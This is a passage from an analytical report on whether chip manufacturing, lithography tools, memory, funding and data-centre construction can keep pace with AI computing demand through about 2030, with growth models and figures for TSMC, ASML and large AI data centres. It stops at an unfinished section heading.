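Investors took these doubts seriously in the autumn. Holloway (2026) reports in *Chip Stocks' Losing-Streak Claims Diverge as SOXX Slides 11.6%* that by mid-October a fund that tracks chip shares had lost 11.6% in 20 days. Mullick (2026) blames chip stocks' losses on the cost of AI infrastructure and expectations of higher interest rates in *US chip stocks face $2 trillion loss*.

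Felix's *Cashing Out on Chips* (2026) traces the start of the fall to a worrying revenue outlook from OpenAI and a breakthrough in chip design claimed by the Chinese memory maker CXMT, with US inflation adding to the alarm. Weaker revenue would leave OpenAI with less money to buy chips. A new competitor would hurt existing memory makers but help buyers, since more memory would relieve a shortage. Inflation makes higher interest rates more likely, which matters most to companies that rely on borrowing.

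Debt became the main worry on 16 October. CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* reported especially heavy losses at CoreWeave and similar companies. 박 also lists calls to slow down AI development among investors' concerns.

Chip companies lost another $1 trillion of market value on 30 October. Tom's Hardware's *Intel’s woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap* attributes this to Intel and the weak PC market, while a BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026) cites doubts that AI spending will pay off. The two explanations may overlap, because AI's demand for memory has made PCs more expensive to build. Shares fell again in early November, when Democratic victories in the US elections raised the possibility that governments would pause data centre construction, according to CNA's *Brutal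 sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026).

The fall is weak evidence that money is running out, since several of its causes had little to do with funding. It could still make funding harder, because companies raise less money from each share they sell and lenders become more careful about what AI equipment will be worth if a borrower fails. The fall had not changed Amazon's and Alphabet's plans by the end of October, when both confirmed that they would spend more in 2027. CoreWeave and other companies that depend on debt would probably have to cut their orders first.

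## The view that AI and robots will speed up building itself

The estimated limits from tools, wafers and money are all based on people continuing to build at roughly today's speed. If AI and robots made construction and manufacturing much faster, lead times would shrink. The economy might also grow enough to pay for investment that looks unaffordable now. Epoch AI allowed for this exception in its warning about money.

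Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) makes the most ambitious case for this view. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the piece a rough research note. The central idea is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories.

### Better-directed workers, then robots, then tiny machines

Forethought expects the loop to start slowly. AI will probably master office work before physical work, because office work leaves more records to learn from and doesn't require handling unpredictable physical conditions. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new AI model almost at once, while Benjamin Todd estimates that making millions of robots would take years.

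At first, therefore, people would still do the physical work and AI would direct them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them in real time, and AI would coordinate whole sites. Forethought multiplies three gains:

- about 2 times from more productive workers
- about 3 times from better-run firms
- about 2 times from office workers moving to manual jobs.

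Multiplying these figures gives 12, which Forethought rounds to a tenfold increase in physical output. The figures for workers and firms come from studies of how much the best outperform the average. Multiplying them probably counts some gains twice, since well-run firms also tend to have productive workers.

The estimate also leaves out machines. Economists often assume that output grows with labour to the power 0.65 and with capital to the power 0.35. On that assumption, gains equivalent to ten times as much labour with the same equipment would raise output by a factor of 10^0.65 ≈ 4.5. The increase would be smaller in a fab, where output depends more on tools than on labour. AI direction would help most where skilled people are scarce. For example, it could help train new optics specialists at Zeiss without taking experienced ones away from production.

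In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and, with other machines, can make everything needed to build more robots. The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Forethought thinks the number of self-reproducing robots could double in about a year with today's physical technology and plentiful AI, an estimate it reaches in two ways.

One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 US manufacturers produced about $0.48 of value for each dollar of physical capital, so a factory takes about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Forethought thinks superhuman AI managers could cut that time by a factor of two to four.

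But factories also depend on mines, power stations and roads, which would have to multiply too. Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), starts with world output of $110 trillion a year and a capital stock of $450 trillion, so the whole economy takes about four years to produce as much as its capital is worth. A robot economy wouldn't need to double the number of houses, so it would probably take between two and four years, before any gains from AI.

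The other method starts from wages. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Forethought rejects this as a doubling time because it would require building new factories in weeks. Allowing for factory construction raises the estimate to one to two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one year.

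The final estimate is "the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" in the appendix. The longer figure seems easier to defend, because the shorter one requires both large gains from AI and very fast construction.

Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper. Forethought argues that if the cost of making robots halves, their number grows twice as fast. It has no trustworthy data for robots, so it uses other industries, where costs have mostly halved after one to five doublings of cumulative production. This means unit costs fell by between 13% and 50% with each doubling, a percentage known as the learning rate.

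Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the pace of growth doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. Any number of doublings would fit within six years, so some other limit has to stop the growth. Forethought expects that limit to be energy, at around 100 trillion humanoid robots.

The last stage is manufacturing at very small scales, because small things are quicker to build. Populations of bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks. These organisms show that physics allows complex things to reproduce quickly, but none of them can make a lithography tool, and nobody knows how to design tiny machines that could.

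### What a build delay does to growth

Halving the cost of robots doubles the rate at which they multiply only if new capacity is ready immediately. A simple model shows how much a delay changes that rate.

Let K(t) be the stock of capital at time t, including robots, machines and factories. Each unit produces a new units a year, and each new unit takes L years to build. The capital that comes into use today was started L years ago, by the stock that existed then. The stock therefore grows by

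dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

If the stock grows at a constant rate g, it is proportional to e^(gt). Putting this into both sides and cancelling e^(gt) leaves

g = a × e^(−gL)

Here g is a continuous rate, so the stock multiplies by e^g each year and doubles every 12 × ln 2 / g months. With no delay, g = a, so if a is 1 per year, the stock doubles in about 8 months. With the same a and a one-year delay, g = e^(−g), so g is 0.567 and the stock doubles in about 15 months. With a two-year delay, g is 0.426 and the stock doubles in about 20 months.

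The table gives the doubling time in months for other values.

| Build delay | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 4 | a = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 year | 15 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 years | 20 | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 years | 24 | 17 | 13 | 11 |
| 5 years | 31 | 24 | 19 | 15 |

If capital becomes eight times as productive, the doubling time falls from 8 months to 1 when there is no construction delay, but only from 24 months to 11 when there is a three-year delay. Doubling capital's productivity doubles the growth rate only if the delay also halves. The acceleration Forethought describes therefore depends on construction times falling as quickly as costs, but its data cover only costs.

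The formula also overstates growth by assuming that the economy reinvests everything and that nothing wears out. It omits the ups and downs that delays can cause. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, proved that an economy with such delays has one steady growth path but oscillates on the way there. These oscillations resemble the chip industry's history of booms and gluts.

Delays don't rule out very fast growth. Even with a five-year delay and a = 1, the stock grows about 30% a year, the threshold economists often use for "explosive" growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) also found that growth could pass this threshold despite investment delays.

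Erdil and Besiroglu instead spread the effect of each investment over time, so that some of it arrives immediately. This gives g × (1 + gL) = a. With a = 1 and an average delay of one year, growth is 0.62 a year, slightly above the 0.567 for a fixed delay. They call the loss of growth minor, although in this example growth is almost 40% lower than it would be with no delay.

Forethought replies that the delay won't matter much at first, because robot makers can take over existing factories. AI companies similarly took wafers that would have been used for phone chips. Both workarounds last only until there is no more existing capacity to take over.

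### What this means for fabs

If an economy could produce as much capital as it owns every year (a = 1), but with today's fab lead times of three to five years, its capital stock would double every 24 to 31 months, or grow 30–42% a year. That is no faster than the chip industry's recent expansion, with leading-edge wafer output growing 30–53% in 2025.

A single industry can grow faster than the formula implies for a while by taking a growing share of other industries' output, as chipmakers do today. But companies still have to start building each fab years before it is needed. If computing power per die keeps rising by 20% a year, wafer output has to grow about 2.1-fold annually for total computing power to grow 2.5-fold. At that rate, a fab that takes three years to build opens when the industry is nine times as large as when construction began. If it took one year, the industry would be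 only 2.1 times as large.

In the formula, a fully self-reproducing chip industry would need an *a* of 6.6 with a three-year delay but only 1.5 with a one-year delay. Robots that shortened construction would therefore help much more than robots that only made it cheaper.

Robots may come too late to prevent a chip shortage this decade. A fab started in late 2026 reaches full output between late 2029 and late 2031. If robots able to build fabs appeared in 2028 and cut the whole process to 18 months, their first fabs would reach full output in 2029 or 2030. That would be too late to help in 2028, when AI may already need half of all leading-edge wafers, and would help little in 2029.

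AI could have an effect sooner inside existing fabs, because this doesn't require a new building. It could reduce the time tools stand idle, find the causes of faulty dies or help technicians install machines. But each gain is limited because a tool can't run more than 100% of the time.

### Why building quickly costs more

Economists have two standard ways to describe why it is hard to invest quickly. The simpler one is time to build. *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Kydland and Prescott, 1982) assumes that new productive capital takes more than one period to construct. Its model fitted quarterly data for the post-war US economy surprisingly well, given how simple it was. *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Christiano and Todd, 1996) examines the planning that comes before construction, which is probably the part AI can shorten first.

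The other is adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding quickly. A builder in a hurry pays for overtime, competes with other builders for the same cranes and engineers, and makes more mistakes. Experienced staff have to train newcomers instead of producing. Doubling the pace of expansion usually more than doubles these costs.

If adjustment costs were the only constraint, a buyer with enough money could get any amount of new capacity at once. Time to build adds a minimum duration that no amount of money can shorten. Real projects have both, since money can speed up some steps but has little effect on others.

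Epoch AI chose adjustment costs for GATE. For ordinary capital the model uses

total cost = I + A × I² / (2K)

where I is the new capital, K is the existing stock and A is one year by default. If investors spend an amount equal to the whole stock in one year, they lose 27% of it to haste. (An appendix to GATE puts the loss at around 70%, but by the model's own formula that is roughly the share they keep.)

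Epoch AI assumed much steeper costs for AI computing, with a power of four instead of two and a timescale of two years. It based the timescale on a study of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. The table uses GATE's default values.

| Capacity added in a year, compared with the existing stock | Cost per unit of ordinary capital | Cost per unit of AI computing |
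|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 times normal | 1.3 times normal |
| 50% | 1.25 times | 3.75 times |
| 100% | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 200% | 2 times | 39 times |

Leading-edge wafer output grew 30–53% in 2025, closest to the second row. At that pace, GATE's defaults make new AI computing cost roughly two to four times the normal amount. GATE tracks the stock of computing power, which has grown even faster than wafer output, so the model would predict an even higher cost. Rents have gone up and memory has become expensive, but AI chips do not seem to cost several times what they otherwise would. GATE's default cost increase therefore looks too steep for the expansion so far. One reason may be that AI companies could take wafers from other products instead of paying for new fabs. Costs may rise more steeply once those wafers run out.

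Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* extends the GATE model to include investor uncertainty, obstacles to workers changing jobs and research benefits that investors can't capture. The model still produces extremely fast growth under many assumptions, and the paper concludes that explosive growth "may occur in a wider range of scenarios" than the researchers had expected.

GATE's results are weak evidence about fabs or robots because the model ranks tasks only by how hard they are to automate. It does not separate physical work from office work, although Epoch AI acknowledges that AI has made slower progress in the physical world. Epoch AI also says the results depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its forecasts.

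### Materials, tests and permits

Critics of the industrial explosion point out that robots can't reproduce without copper, rare metals and energy. Forethought replies that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people used less, found substitutes or improved mining. It adds that, in the long run, capable machines could be made mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, as the human body is.

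That history comes from economies that grew a few percent a year, so people had decades to find substitutes. In an economy that doubled every year, they would have to find them much faster. Erdil and Besiroglu's better reply is that the critics rarely calculate how much a scarce input would slow growth.

GATE lets users add an input whose supply never grows, which makes a rough calculation possible. If that input has a weight of 0.1 in production, ten times as much of everything else yields 10^0.9 ≈ 7.9 times the output, so each unit of capital produces about a fifth less. With a weight of 0.3, the highest Epoch AI allows, each unit produces half as much. Over the billion-fold increase in robots that Forethought imagines, even the smaller weight would reduce output per unit of capital by 87%.

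A scarce input would slow the expansion gradually if producers could substitute other things for it, but they often can't do so quickly. For example, an AI processor is nearly useless without high-bandwidth memory, however cheap everything else has become.

Tests that take a fixed time are harder to get around, and they set a minimum build time. To bring a new fab up to full output, engineers process wafers, look for faults, change the settings and try again. Each attempt takes weeks or months because a wafer goes through so many steps. AI could plan better experiments, run more of them at once or replace some with simulations. But a batch that depends on the results of an earlier one still can't start until that one finishes.

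Suppose robots cut the time for everything else to almost nothing, but tests still took a year. With a = 1, the doubling time would fall from 24 months to 15, still far longer than the days or weeks that Forethought eventually expects. Machines could double that quickly only if they were simple enough to need hardly any testing.

Permits also add time, and better technology does not automatically remove the need for them. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but only if countries kept coordinating, because the rewards for going ahead would be so large.

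They have in mind rules that stop AI everywhere, but a local authority can delay a single power line or fab without an international agreement. Developers can move to a friendlier place, though this is easier for a data centre than for a fab, which needs experienced staff and hundreds of suppliers nearby. AI could prepare applications in days, but officials, courts and neighbours would still want time to consider them.

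### People and organisations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of this transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

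Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They ask whether researchers could do more testing by computer and whether regulators could change their procedures. In their view, people can remove many bottlenecks, but only by redesigning institutions.

This fits the first stage of Forethought's account particularly well, since in that stage people take instructions from AI. Forethought itself says the speed of this stage will depend on regulation and how readily people adapt. Workers may object to wearing cameras all day, and managers may not want to hand over their decisions.

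The usual answer is that new firms organised around AI will take customers from old ones that are slow to change. That may well happen in software or construction, but it is much less likely in chipmaking, where no newcomer could replace ASML or TSMC within a few years. Better robots also would not remove the caution that made these firms plan for less than their customers asked for. They would build faster only if they believed that buyers would still be there when the fab opened.

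Fully automating factories would weaken the argument of Kapoor and colleagues, because fewer people would have to change their habits. But people would still own the factories, approve them and decide whether to build more. The argument is strongest for the next several years, when people will still do most of the physical work.

### Has AI shortened any lead times yet?

In *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026), published in November, executives at a manufacturer, a software firm, a consultancy and a bank give similar accounts of AI making teams of two or three people ten to a hundred times more productive than a year earlier. They say these teams finish projects that used to take dozens of people months, but their companies have trouble using this speed because it disrupts the work of other departments. These are impressions from conversations, not measurements, but they support both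 the view that AI can speed up planning enormously and the objection that organisations can lose much of the gain.

Chip design should benefit early from AI because engineers do it on computers. But Nvidia's releases haven't yet become dramatically more frequent. A little over two years passed between the first H100s in 2022 and Blackwell, and Rubin followed about two years later. Release dates are an imperfect measure, because Nvidia may have used AI to design a more complicated product in the same time.

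Faster design would also help less than it seems. If Nvidia doubled the pace of improvement per die, from 20% to 44% a year, and wafer output grew 30% a year, computing power would grow 1.9-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold. That would close about a third of the gap to today's 2.5-fold growth.

Fabs haven't become quicker to build. In April 2026, TSMC said that construction alone takes two to three years. The older study behind GATE gave 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production. The newest fabs are larger and more complex, so AI may have saved some time that these figures don't show. Data centres do go up quickly, but they did so before AI could help much. Colossus 1 doubled its capacity in five months in the winter of 2024–25, when AI agents could do little of the planning and people did the building.

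## How fast chipmakers and their suppliers are expanding

Because AI hasn't yet made chip factories quicker to build, the supply of chips until about 2029 depends mostly on factories that companies have already started or will start soon. TSMC and ASML raised their plans several times in 2026. TSMC's leading-edge capacity and the world's stock of EUV tools now seem likely to grow by a quarter to a third a year. That is fast for this industry, but far slower than the 2.5-fold growth in AI computing power.

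### TSMC got more out of its existing fabs in 2026

TSMC now expects its 2026 revenue to grow 44% in dollars, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). In January it had forecast growth of close to 30%, Longport reported. The new forecast would bring revenue to about $176 billion, 11% more than the January forecast implied.

Some of the difference came from running existing fabs more productively and converting older lines. None came from fabs that TSMC approved in 2026, because they could not have produced anything yet. The rest may have come from higher prices and a shift to more expensive wafers. So even in a severe shortage, TSMC probably made less than 11% more wafers than it had planned for the year.

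Revenue is a poor guide to capacity for the same reasons. 박 reports that TSMC's capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, but that figure covers all its wafers, including those from old production lines that hardly grow. For example, if leading-edge lines made a fifth of all wafers and grew 30% a year while the rest did not grow, total capacity would grow only 6%.

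The newest lines are growing much faster. TSMC told customers in the spring that its 2-nanometre capacity would grow about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and that its 3- and 5-nanometre capacity together would grow 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. When an analyst asked about these figures on TSMC's July call, C.C. Wei answered, "now is bigger." In October he said 2-nanometre capacity would more than double in 2027, according to the transcript 张 published.

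These figures allow a rough estimate for the leading edge as a whole. In the third quarter of 2026, 2-nanometre chips brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, and 3- and 5-nanometre chips together brought in 61%. If the first doubles and the second grows 25%,

growth of leading-edge capacity = (8 × 2 + 61 × 1.25) ÷ (8 + 61) ≈ 1.34

or about a third in 2027. The estimate gives 2-nanometre wafers too much weight because they cost more than the others, but it also uses growth rates that Wei says are out of date.

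### What TSMC is building, and when it will open

News reports differ on how many fabs TSMC has under construction. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* gives nearly 25, while 郑 gives nearly 20. The lower number fits better with Wei's breakdown of 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. Some of these are packaging plants, and TSMC will take several years to build them all, so the count is a poor guide to how many more wafers it will make in any one year.

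The start dates are more useful. The table compares the plans for 3-nanometre fabs that Wei gave in April, as reported in techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, with those he gave in October.

| New 3-nanometre fab | Start of volume production, April plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Tainan, one more fab | None | First half of 2028 |
| Arizona, second fab | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
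| Japan, second fab | 2028 | 2028 |

Over six months of rising demand, TSMC added one new fab, in Tainan, and moved its Arizona start slightly earlier. Projects already under way therefore seem hard to speed up. The Tainan fab is still a notable change, because TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it has reached its target.

That fab is due to start volume production 15 to 20 months after its announcement, although Wei says construction takes two to three years. TSMC may have prepared the site before the announcement, and it already has staff and suppliers in Tainan. A company starting without a prepared site, local staff or suppliers would need longer.

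In the study of older fab projects behind GATE, average build times in the fastest and slowest regions differed by only about seven months.

Other plans have no dates yet. In July TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing its total there to $265 billion. Wei said this would pay for four or more additional fabs, including packaging plants, but the schedule would depend on the market. TSMC has also sent a team to Texas to look at possible sites.

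### Why TSMC doesn't build faster

TSMC could afford to spend more. Its 2026 capex of $60–64 billion is about 50% above the $40.9 billion it spent in 2025, but revenue has grown almost as fast, so capex has risen only from 33% of revenue to about 35%. TSMC's cash and securities also rose from $110 billion to $126 billion in the third quarter alone.

TSMC is holding back partly because it doesn't fully believe what its customers say they need. Wei says each of them tries to tell him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth." For example, several AI companies may each be planning to win the same users. TSMC therefore makes its own, lower estimate of demand and builds for that, although even this exceeds what it can supply.

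Robert Sanders, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, told Wei that people on the July call assumed demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips was 30–50% above supply. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". If leading-edge capacity grew by a third a year and demand stayed flat, TSMC could close that gap within 11 to 17 months. The shortage lasts because demand keeps growing while TSMC adds capacity.

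Equipment is the other constraint. Each year, TSMC estimates how many tools it will have to buy the following year. By the end of March 2026, it needed 1.5 times as many as it had estimated a few months earlier, and by July it needed 1.9 times that original estimate, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*.

Over the same period TSMC raised its 2026 capex plan by only 15%. It may have to wait until 2027 or later for many of these tools, and some of them, such as chip testers, cost far less than an EUV machine. Inflation has also used up part of the increase. Wei named it as the second reason for the larger budget, after demand.

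In June, Wei said that advanced chipmaking equipment was in short supply and that toolmakers blamed missing components (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July, TSMC's finance chief said he didn't foresee any bottleneck in its expansion plans. These statements seem to conflict, but they could both be right if TSMC plans only as much capacity as it expects to get tools for. Its plans would then already reflect the shortage, and it could not easily exceed them.

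Wei also predicted in June that supply and demand would eventually balance, because companies in the supply chain would not want "to suffer the pain for a third consecutive year". Four months later, TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

Analysts expect TSMC to keep increasing its capital spending. According to 张, their average forecast for 2027 is $75 billion, an increase of 21%, and UBS forecasts $90 billion, an increase of 45%. Most of the money would pay for capacity to make wafers in 2028 and later.

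### What ASML's 30% counts

In its July results, ASML said it could build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, not counting the newer High-NA type. It planned to raise this capacity by 30% for 2027 and was "investigating" another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts this at 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

The increase began before 2027. According to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, the 65 tools are over 45% more than ASML shipped in 2025, so ASML shipped fewer than 45 that year. If it reaches 110, its output will have grown about 2.4-fold in three years.

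That would put ASML slightly ahead of Patel's forecast for 2027, and it would reach his forecast for 2030 about two years early. His ceiling on AI chips would change much less, because if ASML stayed at 110 tools a year after 2028, the world would have about 750 EUV tools by the end of 2030 instead of his 700.

The stock of tools also grows more slowly than ASML's output. If chipmakers had about 275 tools at the start of 2026, they would have 340 at the end of 2026, 425 at the end of 2027 and 535 at the end of 2028. The stock would grow by about 25% a year, and wafer capacity would grow slightly more because newer tools are faster.

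By October this was no longer enough to meet demand. Christophe Fouquet said ASML was looking for ways to expand further, "especially in 2028 and beyond", according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Xinhua describes the 30% increase for 2028 as planned, whereas in July ASML was only studying it.

The supply of EUV tools can change little for 2027. By July, customers had already booked nearly all of ASML's expanded EUV capacity through that year, as Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* reported. ASML has more room to raise output in 2028, but the effect would be small at first. Raising output by 40% that year instead of 30% would add about nine tools, or 2% of the number chipmakers would already have.

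In September ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven. The increases planned by July fit into existing clean rooms, so the new campus probably matters most for output towards the end of the decade.

Upgrades to existing machines could help sooner. ASML's sales of services and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that these sales exceeded expectations. The figures don't separate upgrades from routine servicing, which keeps machines running but doesn't make them faster.

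The number of older lithography machines has to increase along with EUV tools. The typical 3-nanometre wafer Patel describes goes through about 50 rounds of lithography on them. ASML plans to increase its immersion tools by the same percentages as its EUV tools, which would take immersion tools from about 130 in 2026 to 170 in 2027 and possibly 220 in 2028.

### Memory makers are buying equipment fastest

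AI chips already use nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so making more of these chips depends heavily on new memory capacity. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are all expanding. According to StatementDog, ASML expects its revenue from lithography systems sold to memory makers to grow by more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for advanced logic. The memory figure includes tools for ordinary memory as well as HBM, but memory makers are clearly responding to the shortage. They started later than TSMC, which had been expanding for AI since 2023.

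High prices give chipmakers a strong reason to build. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. TSMC's margin was 68%. Wei said TSMC would not raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive that.

A 75% rise in equipment sales increases memory capacity by much less than 75%, because each year's purchases add to a large base of installed equipment. If one year's purchases normally add 10% to capacity, 75% more purchases would add 17.5%. New fabs won't add much supply until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, memory makers have to rely on fitting tools into existing buildings, improving yields and shifting wafers from standard memory to HBM.

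Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines. This could make the company willing to build much more, because it would lose less if demand collapsed, as it has after earlier memory booms. The offers do less to shorten the wait for equipment, because ASML's EUV capacity is booked through 2027. A customer who pays for a new tool today will probably get it in 2028 or take one that would have gone to another chipmaker.

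The memory makers' plans may therefore matter more than TSMC's over the next two years, but the evidence about them is weaker. Equipment sales show how much the companies are investing but not how much HBM they will make.

### Intel, Samsung, Terafab and China

If TSMC can't expand fast enough, other companies could make more of the processors. Samsung can invest its large profits from memory in its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies. Intel has the US government's support. An analyst on TSMC's July call said several American companies were in talks with Samsung and Intel.

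Wei doubts that Intel or Samsung can take much business from TSMC soon. He says a chip designer needs about five years to learn a new manufacturer's process, make test chips, prepare capacity and reach high volume. He also said in June that TSMC's South Korean competitor had set a goal of catching up within ten years, as it had 20 years ago, and he called the goal "a pipe dream". Wei has an interest in saying this, but the long preparation time is a real obstacle. On his figures, a company that chose Intel or Samsung in late 2026 would reach high volume around 2031, or somewhat earlier if it had already made test chips there.

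Packaging is easier to move to another company. Wei said that TSMC's lack of packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth and that he welcomed Intel's rival technology, EMIB-T. If Intel packages more chips, TSMC can sell more wafers. Intel's first important contribution to AI chip supply may therefore be packaging processors made by TSMC.

New fabs at Intel and Samsung would increase the world's chip output if the main limit were clean rooms or TSMC's caution. But they wouldn't increase the supply of EUV lithography tools. If those tools were the main limit, the new fabs would mostly use machines that TSMC could have used, and would probably run them less productively at first.

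The same applies to Elon Musk's Terafab project. TSMC is discussing whether it could use capacity there. Wei said that several kinds of partnership were possible, but that TSMC would have to run the plant. This arrangement would give Terafab the experience it lacks, though it would also take engineers away from TSMC's other new fabs. If construction and ramp-up take as long as usual, Terafab can do little to ease a shortage in 2027 or 2028.

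China has a partly separate supply chain. Because export controls keep ASML from selling EUV tools to Chinese chipmakers, those companies print advanced chips with older machines, which takes more steps per wafer. Huawei's AI chips add to the world's computing power, but they do little for American AI companies, which don't buy them. Chinese memory could have a wider effect. If the claimed breakthrough by the memory maker CXMT leads to large-scale production, it could ease the shortage of standard memory and let other manufacturers devote more capacity to HBM.

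### How AI can grow faster than the factories

AI chip production can grow faster than the factories because AI gets a larger share of the wafers and each wafer yields more computing power. As an approximation,

growth of AI computing power = growth of wafer output × growth of AI's share × growth of computing power per wafer

If leading-edge wafer output grows by a third a year and computing power per wafer grows by 20%, the recent gain per Nvidia die, the total computing power produced grows about 1.6-fold a year (1.33 × 1.2). For AI computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, AI's share of the wafers would also have to grow about 1.56-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.6). If AI data centres use about 25% of leading-edge wafers in 2026, they would need 39% in 2027, 61% in 2028 and 95% in 2029.

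A change of almost this size is already happening. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers will grow by a factor of about 1.4 in 2027. After that, few 3-nanometre wafers will be left for AI to take, although it can still take more of the 2- and 5-nanometre wafers.

The table shows when AI would use 80% of all leading-edge wafers if its computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year. It assumes that memory, packaging, electricity and money don't run out first.

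| Yearly growth of leading-edge wafer output | Computing power per wafer grows 20% a year | 40% a year | 60% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Late 2030 |
| 33% | Early 2029 | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |
| 50% | Early 2030 | Early 2033 | After 2050 |

TSMC's current plans are closest to the middle row. The choice of column makes an even larger difference than the choice of row. Nvidia's move from 5 to 3 nanometres with Rubin should bring a gain of more than 20% for a year or two, but a gain of 60% every year would require comparable improvements in every later generation. On present plans, wafer supply therefore looks sufficient for 2.5-fold growth until about 2029 or 2030.

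After that, growth would fall towards 1.6-fold a year if chip designs kept improving by 20%. Computing power would then double about every 18 months instead of every nine.

TSMC's own forecast also points to slower growth. In January it expected AI chip revenue to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage a year over five years. If computing power per dollar of revenue rises 20–32% a year, the chips' total computing power would grow about 1.9- to 2.1-fold a year. To sustain 2.5-fold growth, AI revenue would have to grow roughly 90–110% a year. Wei said in July that growth was now "stronger and stronger and stronger" than the January forecast, but he wouldn't give a new number.

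The chip industry could still expand faster than planned. Companies raised their plans several times in 2026, and construction approved in early 2027 could add wafers by 2029, especially next to an existing fab. But once AI chips use most of the wafers, leading-edge output would have to roughly double every year to sustain 2.5-fold growth. TSMC expects to roughly double its output of 2-nanometre chips in 2027, starting from a small base. Neither TSMC nor ASML has announced plans to expand that quickly across the whole leading edge.

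## Whether data centres and power can be ready when the chips arrive

A chip from TSMC can't be used until there is a data centre with enough electricity and cooling to run it. Large data centres take longer to build than the chips that go into them, so their owners must start building before they know how many chips they will get. The main dispute is about electricity. Dylan Patel thinks anyone willing to pay enough can get it, while others expect slow grid connections, scarce equipment and local opposition to hold projects back.

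### Two sites from bare ground to a gigawatt

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest AI data centre in the world and one of the fastest built. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs Trainium chips for Anthropic, was built at a more usual pace. The table shows the IT power of both sites, which is the electricity their computing equipment can draw, with dates mainly from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Cooling and other overheads add another 20–50%.

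| Stage | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | February 2025 | February 2024 |
| First chips running | October 2025 (239 MW) | June 2025 (398 MW) |
| Over 900 MW | June 2026 (946 MW) | March 2026 (910 MW) |
| Latest estimate | November 2026 (1,246 MW) | October 2026 (1,037 MW) |
| Planned full size | Early 2027 (1,531 MW) | Early 2028 (1,925 MW) |

Colossus 2 had its first chips running in under eight months, compared with 16 months for New Carlisle, partly because SpaceXAI started Colossus 2 with an existing building. The timing then depended on cooling and power. By September 2025 the company had installed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts, but had not fully connected its gas turbines. The first chips came into use in October, when the turbines appeared ready.

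At New Carlisle, too, the slow part came after the walls and roofs were up. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days (about five months) between a finished roof and a working building, for fitting out the interior and installing racks and networks. Two of the buildings probably took about nine months, because they were still waiting for generators and cooling equipment in June 2026.

Companies often report shorter build times because they count from a later date. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says construction at New Carlisle started in September 2024 and seven buildings were running within seven months. Satellite images show that land clearing began seven months before the reported start.

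Forecasts for the next stage can also be too optimistic. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, SemiAnalysis calculated that Colossus 2 took six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with about 15 months for similar projects. SemiAnalysis thought it could reach a gigawatt three months later, but that took about nine months, which is still very fast.

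### How Epoch AI measures a site from outside

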